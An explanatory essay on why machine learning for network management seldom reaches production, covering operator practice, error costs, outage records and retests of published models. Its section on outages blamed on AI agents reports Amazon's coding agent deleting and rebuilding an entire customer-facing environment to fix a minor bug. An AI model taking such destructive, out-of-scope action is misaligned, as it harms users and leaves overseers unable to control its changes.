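# Why machine-learning research on networks rarely reaches operational use

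## What network operators run, what researchers propose, and what counts as deployment

Machine learning for networking fits models to data to recognise the traffic on a link, detect attacks, choose routes or trace a network fault to its cause. Researchers have published such methods for more than two decades, but network operators have used few of them to manage real traffic. Researchers have offered several explanations for this.

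A network operator is an organisation, such as a telecom carrier, cloud provider, university or large company, that runs a network others depend on. The term also covers the organisation's engineering staff. An operator's production network carries real users' traffic, unlike a simulator or laboratory testbed. A learned tool is any network-management software whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data. A learned controller is a learned tool whose output directly changes how the network or an application behaves.

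### The daily work of an operator

Many operators concentrate the work in a network operations centre, a team that watches the network and reacts when something breaks. GÉANT's *SIG-NOC Tools Survey* (2023) describes 64 such teams, mostly at universities and at the national research networks that GÉANT links across Europe. Of the 17 functions that respondents rated, monitoring came first, followed by problem management (finding and removing the causes of faults) and ticketing (keeping a record of each incident until someone closes it), the same order as in 2016 and 2019. Automation came last, and only 56% of the centres counted it as their job. Of the teams that did not, more than 70% still had some automation in place, which other departments presumably looked after. The average institution used 11.5 different monitoring tools, and nearly 70% of the centres kept their equipment inventory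 in Excel. Only four respondents ran a commercial network, so a large carrier may look quite different.

A monitoring tool polls each device for counters, such as bytes sent and packets dropped, and raises an alarm when one crosses a threshold. An engineer opens a ticket and works out whether the problem is in a cable, a device, a configuration or somebody else's network. Written rules govern the response. The physics laboratory CERN (2018), for example, allotted 15 minutes for critical alarms, which went to operators on duty round the clock, and four hours for non-critical ones, which waited for working hours. Changes to the network also follow a procedure. The equipment maker Cisco (2025) advises operators to plan, document, test and review every change, and to make a new kind of change by hand, step by step, the first time.

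GÉANT reports that 45% of network operations centres were responsible for security in 2023, down from 63% in 2016, as separate security teams took over. Researchers may therefore have to convince one team to adopt a new intrusion detector and another to adopt a new routing method, even within the same organisation.

Between these human steps, software acts by fixed rules. A routing protocol computes the path with the lowest total weight, using weights that engineers have set for each link. A firewall checks each packet against an ordered list of what to admit and what to drop. Some of this software already responds to network conditions. Srinivas Narayana, in a paper collected by Gupta, Durairajan and Willinger in their *Special Issue on The ACM SIGMETRICS Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks*, names congestion control and traffic engineering as classic feedback loops. With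 machine learning, the rule inside such a loop would be learned from data instead of written by engineers. *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, Clemm and colleagues, 2026) describes today's procedures as still "mostly fixed and set offline", with engineers defining the control loops and the possible scenarios in advance. The same input therefore mostly produces the same action, and after an incident an engineer can look up the rule that fired.

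### Tasks that researchers propose for learning

Six tasks recur in the research. Three of them consist in recognising something.

Traffic classification means finding out which application produced a stream of packets, so that an operator can, for example, give a video call priority over an overnight backup. François and colleagues trace how the methods changed. Port numbers, which identify standard services, were enough until applications began to choose their ports dynamically. Operators then matched packet contents against known signatures. Encryption hides those contents, so researchers turned to models that use what remains visible, such as packet sizes and the time between packets.

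Intrusion detection separates attack traffic from harmless traffic. Suppose a laptop that normally contacts a dozen servers tries ten thousand addresses in one night. A rule-based detector catches this only if someone has written a rule for the pattern. Engineers train an anomaly detector on normal traffic alone, and it flags whatever departs from that.

Fault diagnosis means working backwards from symptoms to their cause. One worn optical component can set off alarms on forty devices, and the engineer has to trace those alarms back to the component. François and colleagues note that diagnosis is even harder when a fault comes and goes or only degrades a service.

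In the other three tasks, the software has to make decisions. Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data into a network when it cannot directly measure the spare capacity. The classic method raises the rate until packets are lost, then lowers it by a fixed rule. *Machine Learning for Networking* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes two alternatives. Remy searches in a simulator for good responses to what a sender can observe, and engineers then install the finished algorithm. PCC needs no training beforehand. The sender tries different rates during the connection and moves to the one that scores best on a performance formula.

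Adaptive bitrate selection, or ABR, chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video to suit the connection. For example, when a viewer's train enters a tunnel, switching to a blurrier picture can prevent a stall. Wang and colleagues include CS2P among their examples. It groups past viewing sessions by shared features and predicts the speed of a new connection from the group it most resembles.

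Traffic engineering spreads traffic over the available paths. If the direct link between two cities fills up every evening, an operator might send a third of the load through another city. Software controllers already compute such plans, but François and colleagues write that the methods generally do not scale to millions of paths and cannot recompute the plans within a second as conditions change. A trained model could give a quick approximate answer.

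Congestion control and ABR run at the ends of a connection, on a company's servers or in a viewer's player, while traffic engineering runs in the network between them. Cloud and video companies are therefore best placed to adopt research on the first two, since they control the software they would have to change.

### How researchers train and score a model

In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples together with the right answers, called labels. For traffic classification, the examples might be recorded packet streams, each labelled with the application that produced it. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training as a test set and evaluates the finished model on them, because a model could do well on its training set by memorising it.

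Reinforcement learning needs no labels. A program called an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward, and training favours the actions that lead to the largest total reward over time. For ABR, the state might include recent download speeds and the seconds of video buffered, and the action is the quality of the next piece. A typical reward adds points for a sharp picture and deducts them for stalls and abrupt changes in quality. An agent has to try poor actions to learn that they are poor, which on a production network would give real users worse service.

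François and colleagues observe that training for network management typically requires configurations that can break the network, so they consider a laboratory a more sensible place to train than a live network. But a laboratory network may be smaller than a customer's and laid out differently. The model then has to generalise, or perform well in settings other than the one it was trained in. Any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is a distribution shift, and engineers call it drift when it grows over time. An ordinary test set comes from the same recordings as the training set, so it can't be used to detect either.

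For recognition tasks, researchers usually report three scores. Take an intrusion detector, and let TP be the number of attacks it flags, FP the number of harmless connections it flags, and FN the number of attacks it misses. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector finds;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays low if either score is low.

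Suppose 10,000 connections include 100 attacks, and a detector flags 90 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless connections. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless connections that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 90 / 189, or about 48%, and its F1 is about 0.62. Its accuracy, the share of all connections that it judges correctly, is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With 10 attacks in 10,000 connections instead of 100, the same detector's precision falls to about 8%, so a test set with many attacks can greatly overstate how precise a tool will be on a network with few.

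Even a sound score may measure the wrong thing. Training typically minimises a general-purpose error. François and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions. The usual training criterion treats confusing class A with class B as equally bad as confusing A with C, although an operator may care a great deal about the second mistake and not about the first. For controllers, researchers mostly skip these scores and measure effects such as throughput, delay or time spent stalled.

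An engineer can read a small decision tree from top to bottom. A neural network often has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from its structure why it produced a given output, so it is called a black-box model. Wang and colleagues concede that older rule-based and statistical methods are often easier to interpret and implement. They also concede that machine learning generally comes without a performance guarantee, so designers have to plan for its failures.

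### Five degrees of adoption

People call a machine-learning tool "deployed" in very different circumstances. The ladder below separates them, using the example of a model that predicts which links are about to fail.

| Rung | What happens with the link-failure model | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Offline study | Researchers run it on last year's logs | Accuracy on old data |
| Shadow mode | It runs on live data, and engineers only record its predictions and compare them with later failures | Accuracy on current data |
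| Advisory use | An engineer receives a warning and decides whether to move traffic off the link | Whether the warnings help the people who get them |
| Closed-loop use on low-risk actions | Software moves the traffic without approval, but only if a spare path has room | Effects on the network, within set limits |
| Unrestricted closed-loop use | Software moves traffic off any link that the model marks as failing | Effects on the network in whatever conditions arise |

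The largest step is from recording or recommending to acting. In shadow mode the network never responds to the model's choices, so a controller can appear faultless even if the traffic it reroutes would overload the next link. This matters far more for traffic engineering than for classification.

Some tasks cannot go through every stage on the way to deployment. Narayana points out that the natural interval for a congestion-control decision is one round trip between sender and receiver, which is often a fraction of a second. No person can approve decisions at that pace, or approve the quality of every few seconds of video for millions of viewers. These controllers therefore cannot be used in an advisory role, which is how engineers usually get to know a tool, and their developers have to go from simulation or shadow mode straight to some limited form of live control.

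A single tool can also combine two levels of automation. François and colleagues describe classifiers that attach a confidence score to each output. The system uses high-confidence answers directly and passes doubtful ones to a human expert, whose decisions become new training data. For non-critical tasks, they can also imagine a model that continues to learn in the production network, provided that safeguards keep its decisions within acceptable bounds.

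The ladder doesn't account for how much traffic a tool controls. A controller with full authority over 1% of a company's traffic is on the same top rung as one that runs the whole network. To judge a claim of deployment, readers therefore also need to know whether anyone has to approve the tool's actions and how much of the traffic those actions affect.

### The claim of a gap

The goal of building networks that learn predates most of the methods for doing so. Researchers at the Swedish university KTH coined the term "cognitive networking" in 1998 for networks that would adapt based on past observations. In 2003 David Clark, an Internet pioneer, and three colleagues proposed the Knowledge Plane, a system spread throughout the Internet that would maintain a high-level model of what the network was supposed to do and advise other parts of the network. Casas (2020) concluded in *Two Decades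 of AI4NETS* that both ideas had inspired research projects but neither had brought solutions to real networks.

Casas, a researcher at the Austrian Institute of Technology, called the gap between academic work and deployment "striking" and listed eleven causes, six of which concern data. Network data is complex, diverse and constantly changing. It rarely comes with labels, and events of interest, such as attacks, are rare. There is also no common public dataset comparable to ImageNet, the labelled image collection that computer-vision researchers long used to compare their models. Casas remarks that nobody working on face recognition expects a face with five eyes and three noses, whereas network data can change in ways nobody predicted.

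The other five causes are models that do not generalise from one network to another, the lack of bounds on a model's errors where errors have serious consequences, adversaries who disguise their traffic, black-box models that engineers will not trust, and a shortage of people who know both fields. Casas took part of the list from earlier work on anomaly detection and did not claim it was complete.

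The paper is an expert's argument. Casas counts no deployments and does not test whether removing any of the causes would increase deployment. The causes also overlap, since changing data and poor generalisation are hard to tell apart in practice. Casas's most checkable claim is that most papers apply one method to one dataset of limited size and omit the analysis others would need to reuse the result or apply it in a real network. Those papers stay on the bottom rung of the ladder, whatever operators may think of machine-learning tools.

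A workshop on self-driving networks in June 2023 reached a similar conclusion. Its organisers, Gupta and colleagues, wrote that many of the available tools were "not production-ready" and named four obstacles for researchers: they could not label network data at scale, had no good way to collaborate without exposing private data, struggled to build models that provably generalise, and did not know how to road-test a model safely. The invited speakers came from eleven universities, so this is again the researchers' own account of why operators hold back.

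The Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the body that writes Internet standards, has also taken up the question. In the March 2024 version of a document for its network management group, François, Clemm and colleagues (2024) asked why researchers put such effort into machine learning when their own field "has not adopted those solutions to operate real networks". By July 2026, François and colleagues had changed this to "has not widely adopted" and added a passage crediting machine learning with progress in network security, software-defined networks (in which central software controls the devices) and vehicular networks. The newer version reflects the consensus of the research group, which has submitted it for publication as an informational document.

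The added adverb may correct an overstatement as much as it records a change in practice, and neither version gives a count of operators or networks that could settle which. Both versions state that most proposals remain prototypes or have been tested only in simulation or emulation. Both contain the same sentence about proposals "without large adoption for running real networks", and both attribute the problem to the move from predictable procedures to probabilistic methods. The flat denial in the 2024 version was also not quite consistent with the rest of its text, which already mentioned learned traffic classifiers in commercial products. A classifier that labels traffic for an engineer represents a different level of deployment from a controller that reroutes it, and the 2024 sentence is defensible only if "operate" refers to the controller.

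## How reliable a network must be and what an error costs

Machine learning first spread in products that can tolerate many mistakes. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses a possible sale. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley contrasted such products with networks. They wanted to know why operators detected intrusions almost entirely with signatures of known attacks, when researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors for years. Casas drew on their paper for part of the list of eleven causes. Sommer and Paxson wrote only about intrusion detection, so each of their reasons needs checking before it is applied to other network tasks.

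### Which reasons hold beyond intrusion detection

Sommer and Paxson stressed the consequences of errors, and compared intrusion detection with three fields where machine learning had worked: product recommendation, text recognition and spam filtering. In text recognition, a spelling check repairs many misread letters and a reader can usually guess the rest. A spam filter does harm when it hides a genuine message but very little when it lets an advertisement through, so developers can tune it to let doubtful messages through. They can't tune an intrusion detector to favour a harmless kind of error, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can compromise an organisation.

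When a learned controller is wrong, its output affects traffic directly instead of going to an analyst first. The damage depends on the task. A bad congestion-control decision slows one connection for a moment, while a bad routing decision can disconnect a city. Casas writes that Internet providers and equipment vendors are usually unwilling to accept serious errors, and that it is hard to set tight bounds on the behavior of models fitted to data because unusual inputs can make them err.

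A second difficulty is that training an anomaly detector on normal traffic alone works only if the training data cover everything normal. Textbooks call this the closed-world assumption, and real networks violate it whenever someone installs a new application. Fault diagnosis has the same problem when a fault is rare or new. Congestion control mostly avoids this problem because a sender measures the result of its own choices on every round trip.

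Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. The laptop that tries ten thousand addresses in one night may belong to a colleague who has permission to scan the network. Whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on local policy, which the traffic does not contain. Fault diagnosis has this problem too. A controller's output is already an action and needs no interpretation, but its developers have to express the operator's wishes in the reward, and they can get that wrong.

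Traffic variability affects nearly every task. The mix of applications, the length of connections and the bandwidth they use can vary widely within seconds or hours, even on one network. Sommer and Paxson noted that totals over longer periods are steadier, so variability should affect a forecast of tomorrow's traffic between two cities less than a judgement about a single connection.

Sommer and Paxson's remaining reasons concern evaluation. Recorded traffic contains private communications, so few organisations share it, and attackers may change their behaviour to avoid a detector. Sommer and Paxson thought sophisticated evasion was a small danger in many environments, because most attackers at the time took whatever victims they could find. Developers of congestion control and adaptive bitrate selection have less trouble with both problems, because they can generate their own measurements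 and few people gain from deceiving a video player. Traffic classification is closer to intrusion detection, because some applications disguise their traffic.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

When malicious traffic is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, a flow being one exchange of packets between two computers, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, for a total of 100. A detector with 99% recall finds 99 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless flows. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that are malicious, is then 99 / (99 + 10,000), or about 1%.

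At five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 840 hours, or about 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of about 1%.

The general formula shows what would help. Let p be the share of flows that are malicious, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then:

- precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f);
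- precision reaches 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives f = p × r / (1 − p).

With p = 0.00001 and r = 0.99, f comes to about 0.0000099, or 0.001%. The detector's false positive rate has to be a hundred times lower, and even then half its alarms would be false. It would raise about 198 alarms a day, which two analysts could just about handle. For rare events, the formula implies that half the alarms are genuine only if the false positive rate is about as low as the share of attacks. Stefan Axelsson had applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection about a decade before Sommer and Paxson.

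On a test set in which 10% of flows are attacks, the original detector would have a precision of 99%. Confirming a false positive rate of 0.001% is also laborious. If a detector raises no false alarms on N independent harmless flows, its true false positive rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the developers would need about 300,000 flows that somebody has verified as harmless.

The calculation overstates the work in one respect, because it treats every alarm as a separate case. A misconfigured backup server might set off a thousand alarms that an analyst can dismiss together. Software can also group alarms by computer, or require a second sign of trouble before alerting an analyst. These software measures reduce the number of cases, but someone has to build them in addition to the model.

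The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events. A model that checks 50,000 links every hour for signs of failure makes 1.2 million predictions a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,200 false warnings a day, when probably only a handful of links are about to fail. Traffic classification largely avoids the problem, since video and web traffic are common.

### A few minutes of downtime

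Operators judge controllers by availability, the share of time a service works. A traditional target for telephone networks is 99.999%, or "five nines", which allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year.

If a learned controller adjusts the routing once a minute and one action in 100,000 causes a ten-minute outage, its 525,600 actions a year will cause 5.3 outages on average, or about 53 minutes of downtime. A controller that is right 99.999% of the time would therefore cause ten times the downtime that five nines allows. To stay within that limit, it could cause an outage at most once in a million actions, even if nothing else on the network ever failed. Demonstrating such a rate takes about three million actions without an outage, which is 5.7 years on one network. A company that runs a hundred networks could collect the evidence in three weeks, but only if the networks are alike.

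Shortening outages helps as much as preventing them. If engineers or software could detect a bad action and undo it within one minute, the same controller would cause 5.3 minutes of downtime instead of 53. This is part of the appeal of methods that limit what a learned controller can do or switch to a simpler controller when it performs badly.

Five nines is stricter than some large operators require. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), a study of Google's network failures, gives the company's internal target for user-facing traffic as a few minutes of downtime a month. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), on the networks inside Google's data centres, puts the allowance for one zone, a group of neighbouring clusters of servers, at about four minutes a month. The paper equates this with 99.9% availability, but four minutes a month is 99.99%. The controller in the example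 would cause 4.4 minutes of downtime a month by itself. Ten minutes is a short outage for Google, since about 80% of the failures in *Evolve or Die* lasted between 10 and 100 minutes.

An operator cannot decide whether to accept such a controller from its average performance alone. Suppose it carries 3% more traffic than the existing method whenever it works, but is down for 0.01% of the year. Its average gain is still about 2.99%, so it would look clearly better in a paper that reported average throughput. But most users would never notice the gain, and an outage would affect everybody at once. Slightly faster downloads during the rest of the month do not make up for ten minutes in which a hospital cannot make calls. An operator may also owe compensation once downtime exceeds the promised limit, whatever the average speed.

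Averages are more informative when errors are small and independent. A poor choice by an adaptive bitrate controller stalls one viewer's video for a few seconds, and over millions of sessions the average describes most people's experience quite well. It would be less informative if a flaw affected every player at the same moment. The claim that networks tolerate errors badly is therefore strongest for routing and other shared functions, and much weaker for software that handles one connection at a time.

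### What causes network outages

Outage records show how well today's methods meet these standards. In the European Union, telecom operators must report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA received 188 reports for 2024, the most for any year since it began collecting them in 2012. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts them by root cause. The last column gives the number of affected users multiplied by the hours they were affected.

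| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million |

Of the 35 incidents attributed to human error (19%), 14 involved cut cables and 13 involved faulty software changes or updates. The report classes another 16 faulty changes as system failures. Together, the 29 faulty changes make up about 15% of incidents but account for 524 million lost user hours (515 million in the report's summary), about 30% of the total and more than any other technical cause. Software bugs contributed to 23 incidents and 142 million lost hours. An incident can have several technical causes, so these figures may overlap.

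The shares also vary widely from year to year. Faulty software changes made up the same 15% of incidents in 2023 but accounted for 2,731 million of the 3,906 million user hours lost (70%). One or two very large failures can account for most of the hours lost in a year. Naydenov and colleagues also warn that countries have changed their reporting thresholds over time, and that the data leave out smaller incidents, which may be far more frequent.

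Counting more incidents can give a very different picture of their causes. Romania's telecom regulator, ANCOM, recorded 861 incidents in that country alone in 2024. It attributed 798 to external causes, such as power cuts, severed fibre and problems in partner networks, and only 40 to system errors. Power supply problems caused more than 55% of the total. An operator with a similar record might gain more from batteries than from any routing software, whether or not it uses machine learning.

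Google's records are more detailed, because its engineers write a report on every large failure. Govindan and colleagues analysed all 103 such reports from two years. In nearly 70 cases, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, such as installing new software, upgrading a router or replacing a component. The operation was not always the cause. Software bugs accounted for nearly 35 failures, some of which happened during management operations. The reports cover each kind of failure only once, so they can't be used to calculate how often failures happen.

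Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern in Google's data-centre networks, where management operations had caused at least 58% of outages since 2018. Google responded with CAPA, a system that sits between the software that plans changes and the equipment that carries traffic. Before a change, the planning software must request that CAPA move traffic away from the affected equipment. CAPA rejects the request if too little capacity would remain. It also limits how many zones can change at the same time, monitors the network's health during the change and can reverse certain operations. Over five years, the total duration of outages related to management operations fell by 82%, adjusted for the growth of the network.

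The 82% comes from a comparison over time without a control group, and Google presumably improved other things in those years. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to CAPA because it was the company's main investment in reliability. They also reviewed past outages and judged that CAPA, which they built, would have prevented or softened 84% of them.

These records help explain why operators are cautious about software that makes frequent changes. Changing a network is already one of the riskiest things operators do, and a learned controller would do it continually. The records don't show that a learned controller would handle changes worse than people do.

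### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Failures of learned tools themselves are harder to find in public records. The best-documented large case comes from Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering pages. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of these sites received error messages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

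Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request, estimating whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can use the score to block automated visitors. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

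At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions of the database that produces the file. The program that assembled the file queried the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. The query had previously returned each column once, but after the change it also returned columns from a second, underlying database, and the file more than doubled in size. The traffic-handling software had room for 200 features, and about 60 were in use. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software did not handle the resulting error and crashed.

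The diagnosis took a long time, partly because the failure came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the cluster handled it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to fail at the same time, and the team suspected an attack. At 14:24 the engineers stopped distributing new files. By 14:30 they had installed an older one and most traffic was flowing again, although some services did not recover until 17:06. A website that was unreachable from 11:28 to 14:30 was down for longer than a five-nines target allows in thirty years.

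Outside evidence is consistent with this account. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, detected failures from about 11:30. The servers were reachable but returned errors when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate requests.

In the main failure, the software crashed before it could produce a score. Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Those who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. From a visitor's point of view this was a false positive, but it came from missing output, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it. Cloudflare planned four remedies, none of which changes the model: stricter checks on its own configuration files, more switches for turning off features globally, limits on the resources that error reports can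 consume, and a review of how each module fails.

A filter with hand-written rules could have failed in the same way if it had depended on a file that went to every machine every five minutes. But the model did add to the risk, because it constantly needed fresh data, and Cloudflare sent that data everywhere within minutes, without the gradual rollout that operators use for other changes. The case is good evidence about the software and data that a learned tool needs, but it provides very little evidence about whether models make bad decisions.

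### Outages blamed on AI agents

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by themselves. During 2025 and 2026, companies began to let them write code and change systems, and people blamed them for several outages that followed. The best-documented cases involve cloud services and websites, and none is a clear example of an agent bringing down an operator's network.

The most serious incident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025 and lasted about 13 hours. The trade publication Capacity relayed reports that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system used by customers, and that the agent had deleted and rebuilt the whole environment. According to Tech Between the Lines' *When Your AI Coding Tool Breaks Production* (2026), the engineers had asked Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, a tool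 customers use to track their spending. AWS told Capacity that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

The two versions are compatible. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (February 2026) reports that AWS confirmed its AI system had deleted the environment, but said a person had given the agent more access than it should have had. That is a fair description of the missing safeguard, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose such a drastic fix for a small bug. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, though few would have considered it.

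In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, linked one of the site's crashes to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. This appears to be a failure in advisory use, where people can catch such a mistake only if they have the time and knowledge to check the advice.

A wave of outages in November 2026 shows how easily people blame AI. Within about a week, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their accounts, Microsoft's email service failed and flights were grounded across the United States. The Homeland Security secretary suggested that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected the organisations' explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and Microsoft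 cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The aviation regulator said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment.

The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Other experts thought AI might have contributed indirectly. AI models can find security flaws very quickly, so companies are hurrying to update old software, and engineers who write code faster with AI can overwhelm the people who review it.

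The lack of a clear case of an agent causing a network outage is weak evidence that agents are safe to use on networks, because operators have given them limited authority. For example, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company is extending its use of agents from the radio network to the rest of its operations but keeps human approval for critical changes. An agent that needs approval for critical changes has few chances to cause an outage alone.

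### People and hand-written rules also fail

Supporters of machine learning can cite the same outage records, because engineers and conventional software caused most of those failures, and neither is guaranteed to work correctly. Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* that administrators were already failing to monitor and manage every part of their networks, and that network growth would make this worse.

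Hand-written software can also fail in situations its programmers did not foresee, much as a model fails outside its training data. Govindan and colleagues describe a failure at Google that began while engineers were moving a bundle of links from one router to another. Two sources of information about the network were briefly inconsistent, which triggered a bug that made some blocks of addresses appear to belong to several data-centre clusters at once. Another program was written to expect each block to belong to exactly one cluster, so it treated an entire long-distance network as failed. It moved the traffic of several cities onto a second network, which became overloaded and dropped packets.

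On 20 February 2026, a change to how Cloudflare manages addresses took some of its customers offline. The change unintentionally withdrew the announcements that tell other networks where to send those customers' traffic (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

One possible answer is that engineers can find and correct a faulty rule, while retraining a model may leave the error in place or introduce another. Google's failure reports lend this some support, since they end with a list of repairs meant to prevent the same failure from recurring. But large systems of hand-written rules can also be hard to inspect. Govindan and colleagues mention an inconsistency between two control programs that took several weeks to trace.

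People cause outages too, so the fact that a learned controller might cause one is not enough reason to reject it. But this doesn't show that the controller would cause fewer. People make most of the changes to networks, so they will be involved in most of the failures that follow changes, even if they are very careful. To compare them with a controller, an operator would need to know how many changes each had made and how much damage those changes caused.

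An automated controller can be more reliable per action than engineers and still cause more downtime, because it acts more often. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day and one change in 10,000 causes a ten-minute outage, which adds up to about 7 minutes of downtime a year. The controller from the earlier example causes such an outage only once in 100,000 actions, but it acts every minute, so it causes about 53 minutes a year. Its frequent adjustments may also prevent congestion that engineers would be too slow to relieve. A fair comparison would therefore measure total downtime over the same period on similar networks, which would also reflect the outages each method prevented.

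A fair comparison of outages under a learned controller and a conventional method would have to count failures in the data files and software that keep the model running, as well as bad predictions, since either can take users offline. It would have to run long enough to include rare, severe failures, and report those separately from the average. Both methods would also need the same safeguards, because if an operator introduces a learned controller together with automatic checks and rollback, a fall in outages may be due to the checks.

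The Finnish operator Elisa says that AI automation has cut its network incidents by more than 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). The meaning of that figure depends on what Elisa counts as an incident, which years it compares and what else it changed in between. Google reduced the duration of its outages by a similar proportion with limits that engineers had written by hand.

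## Published models tested again under stricter conditions

Papers on learned tools often report near-perfect scores. Casas complained that most of these papers test one method on one dataset, which shows little about how a model would perform elsewhere. Since 2022, several research groups have retested published models on data less like the training data, or examined more closely how the models reached their answers. Most scores fell, some of them drastically.

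### Nine models, none judged credible

In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported on nine trained models from eight papers and judged none of them credible. They call a model credible only if it generalises and people can trust it, which means that people understand how it makes decisions and can predict when it is likely to fail.

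The eight papers appeared between 2017 and 2023, and each had between 32 and 4,209 citations by the end of 2024. Willinger and colleagues found them through an "informal and ad-hoc survey" of the literature. They kept papers that reported F1 scores close to 1 and supplied enough code and data for others to reproduce the result. They left out further papers based on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset, because they already knew it was flawed and more examples would only have lengthened the list.

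Seven of the nine verdicts come from *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by six of the same seven researchers. The table lists all nine models with the weakness the earlier study reported.

| Task | Model | Weakness reported in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | Neural network | Shortcut learning |
| Detecting Heartbleed attacks | Random forest | Fails on unfamiliar data |
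| Detecting malicious traffic | nPrintML | Spurious correlations |
| Identifying operating systems | nPrintML | May fail on unfamiliar data |
| Identifying smart devices | IIsy | Probable shortcut learning |
| Detecting anomalies | Kitsune | Fails on unfamiliar data |
| Choosing video quality | Pensieve | May fail on unfamiliar data |
| Classifying encrypted traffic | ET-BERT | Not examined |
| Classifying traffic | YaTC | Not examined |

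Pensieve is the only controller among them. The others recognise something.

Willinger and colleagues blame all nine failures on underspecification. Training favours any model that matches the labels in one dataset, and many different models can do that equally well. One might learn the real difference between an attack and a harmless connection, while another might learn a quirk of the recording. The test set comes from the same recordings, so both models get the same score.

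Jacobs and colleagues look for three signs of this. The first is shortcut learning, in which the model relies on an accidental pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The second, spurious correlations, is harder to fix because the data contain so many of these patterns that the model can switch to another when researchers remove one. The third is failure on realistic cases outside the range of the training data.

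### How Trustee audits a model

To find these signs, Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee, a program that produces a decision tree imitating a black-box model. An engineer can then read the tree. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Trustee runs the black-box model on its training data and records the answers.
2. It draws a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and trains a decision tree on part of the sample to reproduce those answers. The true labels play no role.
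3. It compares the tree with the black-box model on the rest of the sample. Wherever they disagree, it adds the case to the data again with the black-box model's answer, so that later trees meet it more often.
4. It repeats the sampling, training and comparison, typically 50 times, and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. It prunes that tree to the few branches that cover the most cases. Ten is the suggested starting point.
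6. It repeats everything so far, typically ten times, and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.
7. An expert reads the tree and judges whether its rules make sense for the task.

Fidelity is an F1 score computed with the black-box model's answers as the ground truth. A tree with a fidelity of 1 gives the same answer as the model in every test case, including those the model gets wrong. Jacobs and colleagues reached a fidelity of 0.99 or higher for all seven models.

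To check whether a suspicious rule reflects a flaw, the researchers change the data in a way that should not matter to a sound model, or record new data, and then run the original model on the result.

### A VPN detector and a Heartbleed detector

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. The detector in the table processes the first 784 bytes of a recorded session as a small image and classifies the session by whether it used a VPN. Its designers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

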